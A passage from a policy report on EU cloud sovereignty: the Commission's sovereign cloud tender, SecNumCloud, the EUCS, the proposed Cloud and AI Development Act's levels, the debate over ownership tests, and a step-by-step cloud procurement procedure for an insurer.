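The Proximus contract was controversial because it includes S3NS, which runs Google's software. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the award as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign if it is governed strictly enough. The Commission agrees, and points out that only EU companies operate the service. The Commission's minimum sovereignty level explicitly allows material foreign dependencies, and EU institutions can send their most sensitive work to the other three suppliers.

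A foreign supplier can still stop sending security patches to a SEAL-2 service, so the Commission overstated its case when it announced that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party".

The SEAL-3 results also raise questions about legal exposure. That level requires complete insulation from non-EU law, yet OVHcloud, a member of the Post Telecom group, was still contesting a Canadian court's order to hand over account data. The Commission may have decided that the group's structure protects EU institutions' data from such orders, but it did not explain this in its announcement.

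Outsiders cannot check how much the minimum levels mattered. The losing bidders' names are not public, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission signs up sovereign cloud partners*, and the announcement gives the winners' levels but not their scores. After questions about its method, the Commission published its guidance and a calculator. It acknowledged there that checking bidders' declarations took significant effort, and it wants to standardise the evidence bidders must provide.

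### SecNumCloud and the unfinished European certificate

France had a pass-or-fail test of digital sovereignty, the SecNumCloud label, before the Commission published its framework, although the Commission claimed that nobody could measure sovereignty until then. Since 2022, the label has required providers to have their head office in the EU. It also caps non-European shareholdings and bars those shareholders from holding a veto or appointing most of the board.

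SecNumCloud caps non-EU ownership of a host at 24% for one shareholder and 39% for all such shareholders together. An American fund with 25% of the shares would therefore disqualify a host, and so would two American funds with 20% each. High scores on other criteria cannot compensate for this, as they could in a weighted average.

S3NS holds the strict French SecNumCloud label, but the group it supplies reached only SEAL-2 under the Commission's framework. The results are compatible because SecNumCloud concentrates on who could force the operator to disclose data, while the framework also considers where the technology comes from.

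The EU has tried to create its own certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). Some early drafts included protection from foreign law at the highest certification level. A 2024 draft dropped those rules, and 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, objected. The EU had not adopted the scheme by mid-2026, so no seller can hold the certificate yet.

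The Commission now wants the EUCS certificate to cover cybersecurity and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to cover sovereignty. It says work on the EUCS will resume. The law that governs such certificates may also be replaced. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which accompany the proposed replacement, would bar "high-risk suppliers" from assessing other companies' products.

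### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

The proposed Act would replace voluntary scoring with four cumulative levels, and a service would have to meet every criterion for a level to reach it. The Commission's tender did not affect what a town hall or a ministry buys, but the Act would bind public buyers across the EU.

| Level | Main requirements | Proof | Approximate share of public-sector work |
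|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, infrastructure and data in the EU | Self-assessment | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and support in the EU; a foreign owner cannot read data, disrupt the service or impose its country's sanctions | Independent audit | 20% |
| 3 | No control from outside the EU, except from recognised countries; staff are EU citizens | Independent audit | Under 10% |
| 4 | Nobody outside the EU effectively controls the software's development or maintenance | Independent audit | 1% |

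The shares are estimates from different sources. The level 1 figure comes from Warso and Irion, the level 2 figure from William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, and the figure for the most critical work, including defence, from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The level 3 share is what remains after subtracting these three.

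Under the European Commission's text, governments would have a year after the Act enters into force to identify which public activities help preserve public order. They would consider how sensitive the data is and what harm foreign access or an interruption could do. Buyers responsible for those activities could use only services at levels 2 to 4, and other public buyers would need level 1. If a current service fell short, the buyer would have up to 12 months to move.

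A buyer could ignore these rules if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The cost exception could become a large loophole because the text does not define "disproportionate".

Providers would pay for their own audits at levels 2 to 4 and have them reviewed every year. A national authority would then decide whether to recognise the service, after giving other member states 60 days to object. The Commission would publish a list of recognised services and keep any withdrawal on it for five years. Customers could claim compensation for losses if a provider broke its obligations, which AWS's sovereign cloud addendum does not offer.

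Level 2 matters most to American providers. William Fry expects that some would have to ring-fence their European operations significantly. They would have to show that their owner's control does not oblige them to apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. The clause in AWS's Customer Agreement that binds both parties to US trade rules looks hard to reconcile with that requirement. The European Commission's annex also requires them to audit the source code of security-relevant foreign software and plan how to replace it if a foreign government restricts it.

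American-owned providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States as an "associated" country. Such a country must not be able to force a provider to degrade or interrupt its service, or to apply that country's sanctions. After the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, the United States would struggle to meet that condition. Warso and Irion warn that a later Commission could still recognise a country under political pressure, and they want the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before it recognises any country.

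The Act has two gaps that matter for AI. It covers software but not hardware, so dependence on Nvidia's chips would not affect a service's level. It bans foreign-operated AI systems from training on data that customers generate by using a level 2 service, but Warso and Irion note that the ban does not explicitly cover all customer data. The ban also doesn't expressly stop a provider from training its own models on that data inside the EU. A public buyer would still need a no-training clause.

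Private companies would have no general duty to use the levels. Companies in highly critical sectors, such as banks and hospitals, could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could make these compulsory in justified cases. Insurers are not on the EU's list of those sectors but could still benefit from the public list of recognised services. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* reports that the Commission hopes level 1 will become the market standard.

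Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. Members of Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). In its budget plan, the Commission assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. The insurer's contract ends in early 2029, so it may be able to consult the list before renewing.

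### Whether the tests are too strict or too soft

A serious argument against ownership tests is that a list of shareholders doesn't directly show whether outsiders can read buyers' data or stop their service. A strict ownership rule can exclude an American service with excellent encryption and accept a European one with mediocre security, which could make buyers' data easier for criminals to steal. The rule also leaves buyers with fewer sellers, less bargaining power and, for AI, often weaker models. Other countries could copy the rule and use it against European exporters such as SAP.

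The Parliament's briefing reports that several interested parties, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. Their argument may be sound even though they have sales to lose.

Supporters of an ownership rule can reply that ownership is a rough but checkable sign of who can give a provider orders. A buyer can look up a company's shareholders, but no court appears to have tested a cloud provider's claim that its American parent cannot obtain its European customers' data. Even good encryption does not protect a customer if the provider is ordered to cut off service. These reasons justify adding an ownership rule to a demanding security standard for work where one disclosure or interruption would do lasting damage. They don't justify the rule for a town hall's events calendar, and the Act does not apply it there.

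The charge of protectionism is stronger against another part of the proposal. When buying innovative cloud and AI services, public bodies would have to give credit for contributions to Europe's technology industry, including the use of European software or hardware. These criteria must stay secondary to the main ones and cannot decide an award, but their purpose is industrial policy. The Commission's framework also mixes industrial policy with sovereignty. Its strategic objective rewards jobs and investment in the EU, which may be good for Europe but do not protect a policyholder's medical report.

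Other critics think the tests are too soft. Warso and Irion argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the present market than to change it, partly because level 2 leaves room for the American hosts' sovereign products. They also fear that buyers could find it hard to justify asking for more than the levels require. Providers could also advertise an official level 1 badge as proof of sovereignty.

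Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital security industry, wants to bar any provider under foreign control from level 3, arguing that exceptions would blur the levels and weaken confidence in them. It also wants to remove the exceptions that let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3. Consistent rules are attractive, but a public body with an office abroad may have a legitimate reason to keep data there, and the draft permits this only when the body explicitly asks for it.

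Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, found almost identical criteria in the Commission's framework and in a "Buy European" plan from EuroStack, an industry initiative. The two sides differ more on how to use the result, so a private buyer can use the criteria without accepting either side's policy.

### A procedure for a private buyer

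The insurer should match the strictness of the test to the harm that a disclosure or an interruption would cause.

| Work | Possible harm | Minimum level | Which invented offer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development, marketing drafts | Small, and staff can wait | SEAL-1 throughout | Both |
| Claims summaries with medical reports | Serious if data leaks, but a second model can take over | SEAL-2 on data and AI, operations and security; SEAL-1 elsewhere | Both |
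| Fraud files on politicians, payments that cannot stop | Lasting damage | SEAL-3 on strategic and legal; SEAL-2 elsewhere | Small host |

It can then go through the following steps for each kind of work:

1. Set the minimum levels and the weights before opening any offer.
2. Choose about 15 questions. The Commission's version has 43, of which 19 apply to every technical layer. Covering only the six layers it treats as essential would mean 138 answers from each bidder, too many for a mid-sized company to check.
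3. Ask for the document behind each answer, such as a contract clause, an audit report or a shareholder list, and give no points for an answer without one.
4. Reject every offer that misses a minimum, however cheap it is.
5. Score the remaining offers with weights that suit the company. The insurer might give 20% each to data and AI, operations and security, 15% each to strategic and legal, and 10% to technology. It could drop the environmental and supply-chain scores, and ignore EU jobs when scoring the strategic objective. If the points in the example stayed the same, the small host would lead by 59.5 to 57.5.
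6. Move five points from one weight to another and calculate again. Moving them from legal to security puts the American region ahead by 61 to 57. If the winner changes this easily, treat the offers as tied and decide on price and the cost of leaving.
7. Test each model on the 500 past claims. None of the eight objectives measures whether the model gives good answers.
8. Copy the winning bidder's answers into the order form as commitments, with a right to leave without paying the remaining minimum commitment if they stop being true. Check them again every year and whenever the provider changes owner.
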